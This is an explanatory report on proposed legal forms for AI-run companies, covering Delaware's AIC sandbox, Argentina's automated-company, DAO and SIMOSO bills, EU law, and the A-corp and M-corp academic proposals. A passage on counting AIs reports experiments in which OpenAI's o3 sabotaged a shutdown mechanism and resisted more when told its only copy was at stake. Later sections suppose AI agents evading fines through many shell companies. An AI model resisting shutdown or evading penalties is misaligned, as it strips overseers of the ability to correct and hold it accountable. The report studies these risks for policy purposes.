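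Dunlin Supply could instead sell the AIC, but only as a whole and only to someone eligible to be a member. The parties must change the public certificate before the sale takes effect, and the buyer takes on all of the seller's obligations. Any other transfer is void. These rules should keep the certificate accurate, but they leave a loophole, because the certificate would not change if Dunlin Supply's owners sold Dunlin Supply itself. The section on transfers also doesn't require the committee to approve a buyer.

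An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no members, and its operating agreement cannot change this. Bayern's method for creating a company with no members therefore doesn't work for an AIC. Members automatically lose their membership if they die, dissolve or go bankrupt.

Bayern also asked what difference a member makes if it can do almost nothing, which is harder to answer. The sworn ability to terminate the agent is a partial answer. Another is the rule that whenever the AIC lacks an AI manager, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new AI manager within 30 days. Both rules assume that the member company has people who can carry them out.

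Dissolving an AIC also does not in itself stop its agent, which could keep selling gaskets afterwards. If the AIC has no member, the last member's legal representative "may" wind it up but does not have to. The Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver to do so, and creditors, the Secretary of State and the attorney general can ask the court to dissolve an AIC that breaks the law or runs short of capital.

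Whoever winds up Dunlin Gaskets collects its assets, pays its debts and gives what remains to Dunlin Supply. Known creditors can be given a deadline of at least 120 days to claim. For other creditors, one notice in a Delaware newspaper can start a three-year limit on claims, and the café company in Leeds is unlikely to see the notice. Participants only have to keep their records for two years after leaving the sandbox, so Dunlin could delete the agent's logs while customers still had time to sue.

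The programme has a similar timing problem. The sandbox lasts 30 months from its launch, which could come as late as six months after the bill becomes law, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law. If the state took the full six months, the act could expire before the committee's final report was due. Legislators would also need to decide what happens to any AIC still paying claims.

### The case for the AIC

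*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) is the fullest public defence of the proposal. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, an AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that prohibiting AI-run companies would probably fail, and that a legal form would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They expect that without such a form, AI-run businesses would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

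This is a good argument for having some legal form, but a voluntary sandbox would mostly attract firms that are willing to be found. Someone who wanted to hide could still let an agent run an ordinary LLC, or register in another country. The sandbox could produce useful evidence about agents under supervision, but less about the firms that regulators have the most trouble tracing.

Supporters also believe that agents already trade without enough accountability. Spotlight Delaware reports that Callahan cited Morgan Stanley's decision to give AI agents access to stock trading platforms and argued that no one is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. The example seems weak because anyone harmed could at least identify a large bank. An agent whose owner nobody could name would be a stronger example.

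The Secretary of State hopes to eventually move the AIC out of the sandbox and into permanent law. The company chapter contains the capital test, the signed records and the rules on registered agents. The sandbox chapter contains the sworn statement that the agent can be stopped, the notices to customers and the ban on dealing with individuals. If legislators made only the company chapter permanent, AICs could sell to the public without anyone having sworn that they could stop the agent.

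The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes the AIC as an entity "with no human in charge". During the test, that is true mainly of daily management. If the member company has real people behind it and its switch works, an AIC in the sandbox is a supervised firm, though it could become an absentee firm if its owners stopped paying attention.

### Comer's letter and other objections

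On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. According to TechSpot, Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an Ars Technica article, reports the main objection, which is that the AIC would help human owners escape responsibility for an AI's reckless or harmful actions. Comer also fears that opaque interests are using state AI initiatives to win rules that keep out competitors.

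According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and poorly justified. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for joining the sandbox and works like any LLC's.

The comparison with an LLC is partly fair, and the capital test gives creditors a protection that ordinary LLC law does not. But human managers can be sued or prosecuted for their own acts. An AIC has no human manager, so limiting the member's liability leaves victims with fewer options than it would in an ordinary firm. Comer's objection is therefore strongest where the agent causes harm on its own and the member acted reasonably, and much weaker where the member ordered the harm or left the AIC short of capital.

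Comer's questions about industry involvement have some basis. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai" that is developing the framework for industry engagement with AICs. Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee that admits applicants. Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the proposal. The draft does not require committee members to step aside over conflicts of interest, although the state's general ethics rules may.

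Delaware also has a financial interest in the new company form. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so a few test companies would bring in almost nothing, which gives the state a reason to make the form permanent and popular. Patibanda-Sanchez, who would oversee the test, has already told the AI Commission that a new company form would be "a huge benefit".

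The attorney general, who would also have a vote on the committee, is an elected official. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry had run an advertising blitz in the Democratic primary. The advertisements may have had nothing to do with AICs, but they are another reason to want the committee's work to be public.

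The secrecy provisions would make that difficult. Government Technology reported that when the AI Commission backed a sandbox in 2025, Callahan promised to involve regulators "and the public" from the start. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that the records exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability. Confidentiality may encourage firms to be frank about failures, and some applications would contain trade secrets. With a narrower exemption, the state could protect trade secrets and still publish each AIC's waivers, its serious incidents and the name of a person who can stop its agent.

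Meyer's office has said it is reviewing Comer's letter. Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November 2026. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass because it would impose a tax and fees.

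## Argentina's bill for automated companies

Argentina is further along than Delaware, where nobody had introduced the draft by late November. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. Milei has promoted it as creating "non-human corporations", run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. The bill itself does not go as far. It contains two separate devices, and only one of them, a new type of company for DAOs, clearly requires human administrators, although it sounds like the more autonomous of the two.

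### An ordinary company with a label

Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, describes an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without needing employees. Such a company would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the bill as letting AI agents "own and operate a company with no shareholders at all", which seems too strong.

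A company without employees can still have owners and directors. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, current Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons. Those persons may be humans or legal entities represented by humans. Companies already own other companies, so human shareholders are in a sense optional.

Some of the bill's most important changes for tracing companies don't mention AI. Current law forbids a single-member company from forming another. According to Marval, the bill would allow every type of company to have a single member, and would let such companies hold stakes in each other. Someone could then build a chain of owners like the one above Marram Lamps entirely from Argentine companies with one owner each. The bill would also stop public registries from issuing rules that restrict the law or add conditions to it. A registrar might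 therefore be unable to require every automated company to disclose who can switch off its agent.

Accounts differ on whether anyone has to answer for an automated company's AI. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original bill let companies use AI for administrative decisions without specifying a responsible human. The Next Web cites legal analysis that finds a "human floor", because directors can still be held responsible for an AI system they set up or oversee. Both accounts could be right, since the bill apparently leaves directors liable where a company has them but doesn't require the company to put anyone in charge of the AI. Petra Cremaschi's *La Inteligencia Artificial aplicada al órgano de administración de sociedades* identifies new questions about how much care administrators must take.

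iProfesional goes wrong when it extends the point to DAOs, which it reports could have operated with no human at all. The bill's articles on DAOs are much stricter.

### The DAO company

Articles 258 to 265 create the second device, the Decentralised Autonomous Operational Company. Its members hold tokens instead of shares, and blockchain software carries out its governance and operations. A company that uses a blockchain only as a tool doesn't qualify. Like the DAO laws in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, the bill gives legal personality to the organisation, not its software.

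Article 260 requires the administrators to be human. The company can have one or several, and must enter their appointment and removal in the public register. An investigator would therefore have at least one name to start from, although that person could be a nominee.

A second human, the promoter, signs the founding document and sets the company up. The Next Web reports that the promoter "answers without limit for the company's obligations at formation", but that critics doubt this liability will be worth much once the software is making decisions nobody fully understands. It will probably be worth nothing by then, because the promoter is liable, jointly with the company, only for what happens during formation, and registration passes those obligations to the company alone. If the promoter rents servers for $20,000 before registration, the hosting firm can pursue her personally until the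 company is registered. A customer whom the software cheats a year later cannot use the same rule against her.

After registration, the company must cover any harm its software causes, so victims have to rely mainly on the company's assets. An administrator is personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the company's statutes or its instructions. These grounds do not cover harm by the software that no administrator ordered or could reasonably have prevented.

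The most original part of the bill concerns identification. The public founding document must explain how the software ensures that only people who have already passed identity checks can buy or transfer tokens. The software could, for example, keep a list of approved wallets. If Ana and Bruno have passed the checks and Carla has not, Ana can sell her tokens to Bruno, but the software rejects any transfer to Carla. An ordinary share register records a sale after it has happened, so this check comes earlier and is harder to ignore.

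The list can still miss a change of control. Ana could sell Carla the private key to her wallet without moving any tokens, or she could keep the key and accept a fee to vote as an AI agent tells her. In both cases the list would record the token holdings accurately, but it would name Ana, who no longer decides how to vote.

If somebody changes the software so that it no longer identifies members properly, the company must dissolve. This rule is sensible because otherwise a DAO could pass the checks at registration and then remove them. But, as with Delaware's AICs, dissolution alone would not stop the software. The company must also dissolve if its main program can never run again, or if it permanently loses access to the program through no fault of its members. In the last case, a liquidator might find the company's money on the blockchain but be unable to move it.

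Inspectors can demand any information about how the company's technology works. If part of the software is a trade secret or someone's intellectual property, they need a court order. The company's digital accounts must be publicly verifiable and readable, and must let someone reconstruct its finances at any past date. The government would later decide what the accounts must contain at a minimum. If the company has to register with the Financial Information Unit, Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its representatives must also serve as compliance officer. This will mostly affect companies that deal in cryptocurrency.

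An Argentine inspector could use these powers to learn a great deal about a DAO that cooperates, but a foreign regulator would still have to ask Argentina for help.

### Milei, Harari and the Dutch East India Company

Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would deal with a named structure instead of software operating out of sight. Supporters of Delaware's draft make a similar argument. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*).

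The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the liability gap that company law is meant to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. According to The Next Web, Harari answered that the Dutch company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then rule the region as a private empire. He added that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

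In the Dutch example, however, humans were in charge throughout. The company had directors, and its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, led the attack. No regulator was close enough to stop it, since the Dutch authorities were months away by ship. The example warns about companies that act far from the state that chartered them, more than about companies without people. This problem still applies to Milei's plan, because he wants Argentina to charter AI businesses that will sell worldwide.

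Milei is right that a registered company gives a court a defendant. But registration would be voluntary, as in Delaware, and a company with nobody behind it may not respond. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) identifies the probably harder legal problem of how to attribute intent, liability and evidence when a business has no human operators. Suleyman's point seems less relevant to this bill, because the company, not its AI agents, would have legal standing.

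Harari's objection is strongest against the automated company in the original bill, which did not designate anyone to answer for the AI. It is weaker against the DAO company, which has human administrators. Tomeo (2026) argues in *Milei vs. Harari*, as many Argentine critics do, that innovation should not become an excuse to weaken principles that have worked for decades.

### The government's retreat

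Sturzenegger presented the bill to the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June and distinguished between two types of company (Convergencia Latina, *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*, 2026). Senators and experts raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the ruling bloc revived it (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). The next day's papers reported a row between Patricia Bullrich, who leads the bloc in the Senate, and Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the national companies inspectorate (Perfil, *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen*, 2026).

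On 19 August Bullrich announced that automated companies would now need a responsible person, so that liability would not "come to nothing" if one of them caused a disaster. iProfesional called this a U-turn and reported that the responsible person would have to be human.

Bullrich spoke of "physical" people who would be responsible, but she also said that the administrative body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems, and a legal person can be a company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise reports that the responsible party could be a human or a legal entity. Unless the final text rules this out, one automated company might serve as the responsible person for another. Competence to control a system also doesn't guarantee the power to stop it, which Delaware's draft requires applicants to swear they have.

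As of 20 August, the bill was still in committee and the change had no final wording. The Senate was not expected to vote before the second week of September.

Provinces also object to parts of the bill. On 20 August the senate of Corrientes passed *Resolución Nº 14*, which asks the province's national senators to seek changes to several articles. Argentine provinces run their own company registers, and Corrientes objects to deadlines, procedures and compulsory data transfers imposed by the national government. The dispute is about federalism, but it also affects tracing, because an investigator who doesn't know where a company is registered can search one national database more easily than two dozen local ones.

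### The rival bill on human responsibility

Marcela Pagano, a member of the lower house (the Cámara de Diputados), has proposed an alternative known as SIMOSO. Her *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* accepts automated companies and DAOs and gives both limited liability, but it requires every company to have at least one responsible human who lives in Argentina and whom the authorities can identify.

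A low-risk company counts as registered if the registry doesn't decide on its application within 24 working hours. That period starts only once the applicant has identified the company's beneficial owners, which makes the rule less useful to an AI agent creating companies in bulk. Random audits could cover up to 5% of companies registered under the simplified rules each year, so a false declaration would have a good chance of going undetected for years unless auditors chose their targets well.

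SIMOSO counts as a beneficial owner any human who holds more than 10% of the capital or votes, directly or indirectly, or who has effective control by any other means. It would therefore catch the five 20% holders who escape the Marshall Islands' threshold. Ten people with exactly 10% each would escape, unless one of them really ran the company. The 10% figure is not new in Argentina, whose anti-money-laundering rules have used it since 2021. SIMOSO adds more in what it does with the information:

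- the owners' names go into a digital company file, whose non-sensitive data anyone can read free of charge
- a group of companies must register its whole control structure and the human at the top
- no layer of companies, contracts or technology may get in the way of identifying whoever ultimately controls or benefits
- a DAO that does not identify its owners loses limited liability

No human controls Marram Lamps, so it could not truthfully complete the form. SIMOSO would stop it from registering, much as FATF standards should stop it from opening a bank account. If the founder left after registration, other rules would be needed to detect the change.

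Under the bill, each automated company must always have a "responsible human" in Argentina who answers for the lawful operation of its AI and for its obligations to workers, consumers and the tax authority. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, administrators and shareholders who allowed this become personally liable for debts that arise during the vacancy. For example, if the responsible human resigned on 1 March and nobody replaced her until 1 May, a customer defrauded by the company's AI in April could pursue those shareholders' own money. This gives owners a strong reason to fill the post, but it can't work when a company's only shareholder is another empty company.

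The rule for anonymous DAOs goes further. If a DAO has neither a human contact nor identifiable owners, anyone who governed its software in practice or "benefited from its activity" is liable without limit. Read literally, the rule could cover someone who received a small payment in tokens and never voted, the same flaw as in Knobel's broadest definition of ownership. The people it makes liable are also hard to find, because it applies only when the DAO is anonymous.

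SIMOSO would also require larger or riskier automated companies to carry liability insurance, which Delaware's draft leaves optional. Before setting a price, an insurer would want to know who can stop the agent. All automated companies would have to keep records that let officials reconstruct important AI decisions. A register of critical AI systems would be voluntary, but if a company used it, the responsible human would be presumed to have acted diligently. Provinces could also choose whether to join Pagano's national network of registers. This avoids Corrientes's objection but would let an evasive company choose a province that stays out.

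The table compares who would answer for an Argentine AI-run business under each version.

| Version | Who must be in place | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Automated company, May bill | Nobody specifically for the AI | Directors, if any, answer for their own conduct |
| Automated company, August proposal | A human or a company able to control automated systems | Not yet settled |
| DAO company, May bill | At least one human administrator | Deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of law, statutes or instructions |
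| SIMOSO | A responsible human living in Argentina | Lawful operation of the AI, plus taxes, workers and consumers |

None of the four clearly requires this person to be able to switch the AI off. A nominee could fill the post under any of them, though SIMOSO would make that riskier for him.

### Selling into the European Union

Hornero Automatizada is a hypothetical automated company registered in Buenos Aires. Its AI agent sells hotels in Spain and Germany software that ranks job applicants. Sales are €2 million a year. The company rents servers in Frankfurt, and its only shareholder is another Argentine company.

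Argentina treats companies formed there as tax residents, so Hornero owes Argentine tax on its worldwide profits. Other countries may treat it as a resident too. Spain, for example, also counts a company as resident if its business as a whole is directed and controlled from Spain. Tax authorities usually decide this by looking at where the directors actually make the important decisions, but at Hornero the agent makes those decisions.

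To decide where Hornero is managed, it makes more sense to look for a human who sets the agent's goals than to look at where the agent runs. The agent runs in Frankfurt, but it could move to a server in Dublin overnight or run in several countries at once, and a hosting company may shift the work without telling anyone. If Hornero's founder lives in Madrid and rewrites the agent's instructions every month, Spain has a good claim to be the place of management, even if someone in Buenos Aires signs the papers. If she wrote them once and never looked again, the claim is much weaker. If no human directs the agent at all, a test based on the place of management may not point to any country. Hornero would then be resident only in Argentina, because it was formed there.

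A company formed in a country that used only the management test could end up with no tax residence. In 2013 a US Senate subcommittee found that this had happened to an Apple subsidiary formed in Ireland and managed from California, because Ireland based residence on where a company was managed and the United States on where it was formed. An AI-run business might end up in the same position without any human managers.

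If both Argentina and Spain claim Hornero as a tax resident, a tax treaty can settle which country's claim prevails. Older treaties usually use the place of effective management, which raises the same problem again. Under the OECD's model treaty since 2017, the two tax authorities try to agree case by case, and a company may lose treaty benefits if they fail. Even if Hornero isn't resident in Germany, Germany could tax its profits from a fixed place of business there. Under OECD guidance, a server can count as one if it is at the company's disposal, but ordinary web hosting generally isn't enough.

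The EU AI Act is easier to apply. It covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and some foreign companies whose AI produces output used in the EU. A provider can be a natural or legal person or another body, so Hornero qualifies. Milei is right that the legal form helps here, because if an unregistered agent sold the same software, regulators would first have to find a provider.

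Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" under the Act. A non-EU provider of such a system must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before offering it there. The representative keeps the technical documents available for ten years and deals with the authorities. If it has reason to think that Hornero is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. Foreign developers of general-purpose AI models also need a representative, except for some open-source models, but using somebody else's model wouldn't by itself make Hornero a developer.

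The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as recruitment by up to 16 months.

If Hornero instead sold leather bags and used its agent only to set prices and order stock, it would not need a representative under the AI Act. It would probably need one under EU data protection law if it regularly sold to people in the EU, and EU product safety law would require a business there to take responsibility for the bags. Either requirement would give investigators the name of a person or company in the EU, though not necessarily one that controls Hornero.

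Suppose the recruitment software marks down applicants over 50 and the high-risk rules apply. The fine for breaking a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a small company the lower figure is the limit, so Hornero would face at most €60,000. A Spanish authority could try to seize money that hotels in Spain still owe Hornero. It would have more trouble collecting the fine in Argentina, because courts are generally reluctant to collect another country's fines. The representative can be fined for neglecting its own duties, but it does not become liable for Hornero's fine merely by accepting the job.

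A rejected applicant in Madrid would probably do best to sue the hotel. The hotel is the employer that rejected her, it has property in Spain, and EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring. The AI Act also requires the hotel to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, so it could not easily blame the software. The hotel might then have to pursue Hornero in Argentina. Under SIMOSO, the hotel would find a responsible human there, though it is unclear whether that person is liable for breaches of European law. Under the government's original bill, it might find only the shareholder company, which is not normally liable for Hornero's debts.

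Buyers of faulty goods have more options. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If Hornero sold electric heaters and one burned down a flat in Lyon, the owner could claim from the importer or from Hornero's authorised representative for the product. If there were neither, she could claim from the warehouse business that stored and sent the heater. But if the agent sold the heater through its own website and posted it directly from Buenos Aires, there might be none of these in the EU, and she could claim only from Hornero.

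## Recognise AI-run companies or require a human in control: two opposed proposals

Argentina's rival bills differ on how firmly a human must answer for an automated company. Two academic papers from 2026 differ on the more basic question of whether the law should give AI agents companies to run or require a human to control every company. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a legal form designed for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, favour requiring human control. Their paper, *The Rights Monster*, argues that "machine corporations", or M-corps, would start a slide towards AI systems with rights and humans without power.

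### Thin and thick identity

The A-corp paper opens with a hypothetical case set in 2030. Someone accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to study nearby access points. The connection improves, but three months later two FBI agents visit because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody recognises the agent named in the logs, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

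Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think an investigator needs to establish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI agent's action to the human behind it, much as know-your-customer (KYC) checks tie a payment to a customer. An investigator can establish it even if nobody learns which of the seventeen copies did what. Thick identity singles out the AI agent that acted, meaning a lasting unit with a stable and coherent set of goals.

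The paper argues for thick identity even when a human is available to sue, using the analogy of a Wal-Mart employee who murders people. Wal-Mart should pay if a manager ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them, but usually it could not have known. The employee knows her own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it, so the law punishes her as well. AI agents also make decisions that their owners never see, and an owner who checked every one would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

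A penalty works only if it falls on whoever made the decision. The paper uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna always gets the blame. Betty can misbehave freely if she doesn't care about Anna. If each twin is content as long as one of them prospers, punishing either is useless, and Anna may even confess to protect Betty. The law should treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the devoted twins as one. In a similar case, a Brazilian court ordered two identical twins to each pay child support when a DNA test could not show which of them was the father and neither would admit it.

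AI agents are hard to count. Copies may share a goal or compete with each other. A team may mix models from several companies, and a subagent may exist for only a few seconds. An agent can also change gradually as it receives new memories, instructions and model updates, until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

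The evidence on whether models care about their copies is thin. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. According to the paper, this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to copies, but the models may have been reacting to the more dramatic wording.

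### How an A-corp would work

Humans would own an A-corp, and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a summary for lawyers by the same authors, compares it to the ordinary corporation, which gave people a registered name to sue and identifiable assets to claim against when large enterprises had made it hard to say who was responsible.

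The owner would give an AI manager a master key, a secret code for signing digital messages. The manager could then issue "tokens" with narrower powers. In the internet example, one copy's token might let it inspect the network settings but not change them, while another's might let it spend up to $100. A public registry would hold the matching public keys and could list the limits on each agent's authority. A bank could check a signature against the registry in milliseconds, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine, and a purchase above the limit would fail.

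Anything signed with the company's credentials would count as the company's act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee went beyond her job, but an A-corp could not make this argument about a subagent, because the law would not recognise the subagent. In the FBI's case, investigators would trace the token to the master key, the key to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owner, regardless of how many copies there had been.

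This deals well with the copies, but tracing an A-corp to its human owner depends on the register of owners. A-corps would have to disclose their owners, and a transfer of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. But the paper also says that an A-corp's credentials need not reveal the human to the other party in an ordinary sale, so it is unclear how easily a customer could look up the owner. The American disclosure statute it cites for identifying owners now exempts every company formed in the United States. Medina (2026), in *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth*, reports that similar reforms promised after that leak of offshore company records have fallen short "in New York and beyond". A nominee could also own an A-corp as easily as any other company.

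An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they left the company short of capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib defend the limit partly because it encourages people to use A-corps, and partly because making an owner pay for harm she could not have prevented would not deter anyone. They would accept stricter liability if experience showed a need for it.

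They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, some agents will present false credentials, and some buyers and platforms would rather not know who they are dealing with. They want the law to eventually make AI agents take public-facing actions through A-corps and make businesses check the agents' credentials. This goes much further than Delaware's sandbox, which is voluntary. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

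### Why AI agents might sort themselves into companies

The register would provide thin identity. For thick identity, the paper relies on an economic argument that would spare regulators from working out what any agent wants:

1. Whatever an AI agent's goals are, it needs resources to pursue them. Above all it needs computing power, because without that it cannot run.
2. The agent holds money and buys computing power through an A-corp.
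3. Any agent with the master key can spend everything the A-corp owns, and the law offers no remedy if a keyholder shares the key with an agent that misuses it.
4. A keyholder will therefore share broad powers only with agents that it is confident have the same goals, and give other agents narrow ones.
5. Some keyholders will misjudge this. Their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects, run out of computing power and fail.
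6. The surviving A-corps will pursue fairly coherent goals. A fine will take resources from the agents best placed to prevent an offence, so they will take precautions even if they don't care about the law.

Suppose one copy of an agent is instructed to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key to the company's resources. It might let the Copenhagen copy research taxis to the airport and give it more authority if it proves reliable, much as human founders do with new employees. The Copenhagen copy would accept because it can do nothing without those resources.

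The claim about computing power seems the most secure part of the argument, because an agent needs a computer even if it can do without an office or a good reputation. But it may not have to earn the money for one. Andon Market kept trading while Luna's $100,000 shrank to $60,000, because its founders were willing to fund an experiment. Badly organised A-corps will therefore fail only if their owners stop funding them.

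It is much less certain that agents would have to use A-corps. They could hold cryptocurrency, or work through an ordinary LLC with a human name on its papers. LoPucki warned that algorithmic entities would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments could enforce the rule by controlling access to things that are hard to do without, such as American customers and computing power. That is plausible for an agent that needs a large data centre, but less so for a small open-source model running on someone's own machine.

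The argument also assumes that agents will try to keep their companies going. An agent told to raise as much money as possible by Friday has little reason to preserve its A-corp after that. *Human Indignity* (2018) described a "suicidal corporation", which another company creates to achieve a goal, legal or not, and which then ceases to exist so that its creator avoids responsibility. The threat of losing future resources would not restrain such a company.

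Even a company that plans to last may break the law. Competition favours companies that keep their money, including those that break the law and never pay a fine. Where regulators rarely catch offenders or rarely collect fines, the surviving A-corps could be well-organised offenders.

The case of the twins raises the most serious difficulty. If copies of one agent run a thousand A-corps, and every copy is content as long as any of the companies prospers, then fining one company is as useless as punishing Anna. The paper mentions this possibility in a footnote and replies that registration and capital cost money, that splitting up would disrupt a company's work, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries. But big human-run groups often have hundreds, and the cost depends on what the law demands. A thousand charters would cost $1 million a year at the $1,000 that Delaware proposes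 for each AIC, so the capital each company had to hold would matter much more than the fee.

### The M-corp scenario

The case in that footnote resembles Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, in which thousands of M-corps from the Marshall Islands tie up a regulator in court while they move assets among themselves. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person overwhelms a computer network with false identities. Here each identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

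Courts can already deal with some of this. They can often undo a transfer that a debtor made to keep money from its creditors, freeze assets before a trial, and occasionally treat a group of companies as one. But the regulator must first show that the companies belong together. With a human-run group, it can look for common owners and directors. With M-corps, it might have to show that copies of one agent, or agents that share a goal, run all of them. Hoel and Aguirre therefore face the same problem of thick identity as the A-corp paper, although only the A-corp paper makes it central.

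Idaho passed the first state law against AI personhood in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and at least four states now have one. Like Bayern's company with no members, an M-corp would probably fall outside these laws, because only the company needs to be a legal person, not the AI that runs it.

In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, a summary for general readers, Hoel (2026) argues that an AI running a company "inherits" the rights companies have gained over several centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. Strictly, the rights belong to the company, as they do when a human chief executive runs it. But if no human directs the company, the AI decides how to use them, which for most purposes is equivalent to having them.

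Hoel also expects some AIs to use any rights they receive to press for more. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) names several human groups that already campaign on AIs' behalf, including the Sentience Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights. Whether this pressure would turn a company form into full personhood is speculative. Ordinary companies gained many rights without ever gaining the vote, though unlike AIs, they couldn't argue for it themselves.

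Much of *The Rights Monster* concerns consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would not be the kind that justifies human-like rights. This conflicts less with the A-corp paper than it appears to, because Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take no position on whether AI is conscious. They want A-corps because they expect fines to change how AI agents behave.

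### What a fine deters

Suppose an illegal scheme would earn a company $10 million, with a 30% chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. The scheme is worth $4 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would go ahead. To deter it, regulators would need to raise the fine above $33.3 million or the chance of a fine above 50%.

Now suppose the company has paid its profits to its owner or a sister company, and a court can find only $1 million. The expected penalty falls to $300,000 and the scheme is worth $9.7 million. A bigger fine no longer helps, because even a $200 million fine would bring in only $1 million. Catching the company every time would only reduce the scheme's value to $9 million.

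| Situation | Expected penalty | Average profit from the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a $20 million fine, all collected | $6 million | $4 million |
| The same, and the court also takes back the $10 million gain | $9 million | $1 million |
| 30% chance of a $20 million fine, only $1 million collected | $0.3 million | $9.7 million |
| Certain to be caught, only $1 million collected | $1 million | $9 million |

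Companies with empty accounts are an old problem, but a new kind of legal person could make them more common. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, but holding the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing.

A human manager also weighs the risk to herself. Suppose the scheme needs her approval and would earn her a $200,000 bonus. If there is a 30% chance that regulators catch the company, and a one-in-three chance that she then goes to prison, her overall risk of prison is 10%. If prison would be as bad for her as losing $5 million, her expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the bonus, so she should refuse. Her risk is the same however much money is left in the company's account, because a prison sentence, unlike money, cannot be moved to a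 sister company.

The company could try to buy her agreement with a bonus of $600,000, which would more than compensate her for the risk and leave most of the profit. But the payment would look odd to an investigator, and if she were caught she could offer prosecutors evidence against whoever had paid it. The threat of prison therefore also gives prosecutors a potential witness, which they would not have in a case against an M-corp. The one-in-three chance of prison is probably an overestimate, since corporate offences rarely end in prison.

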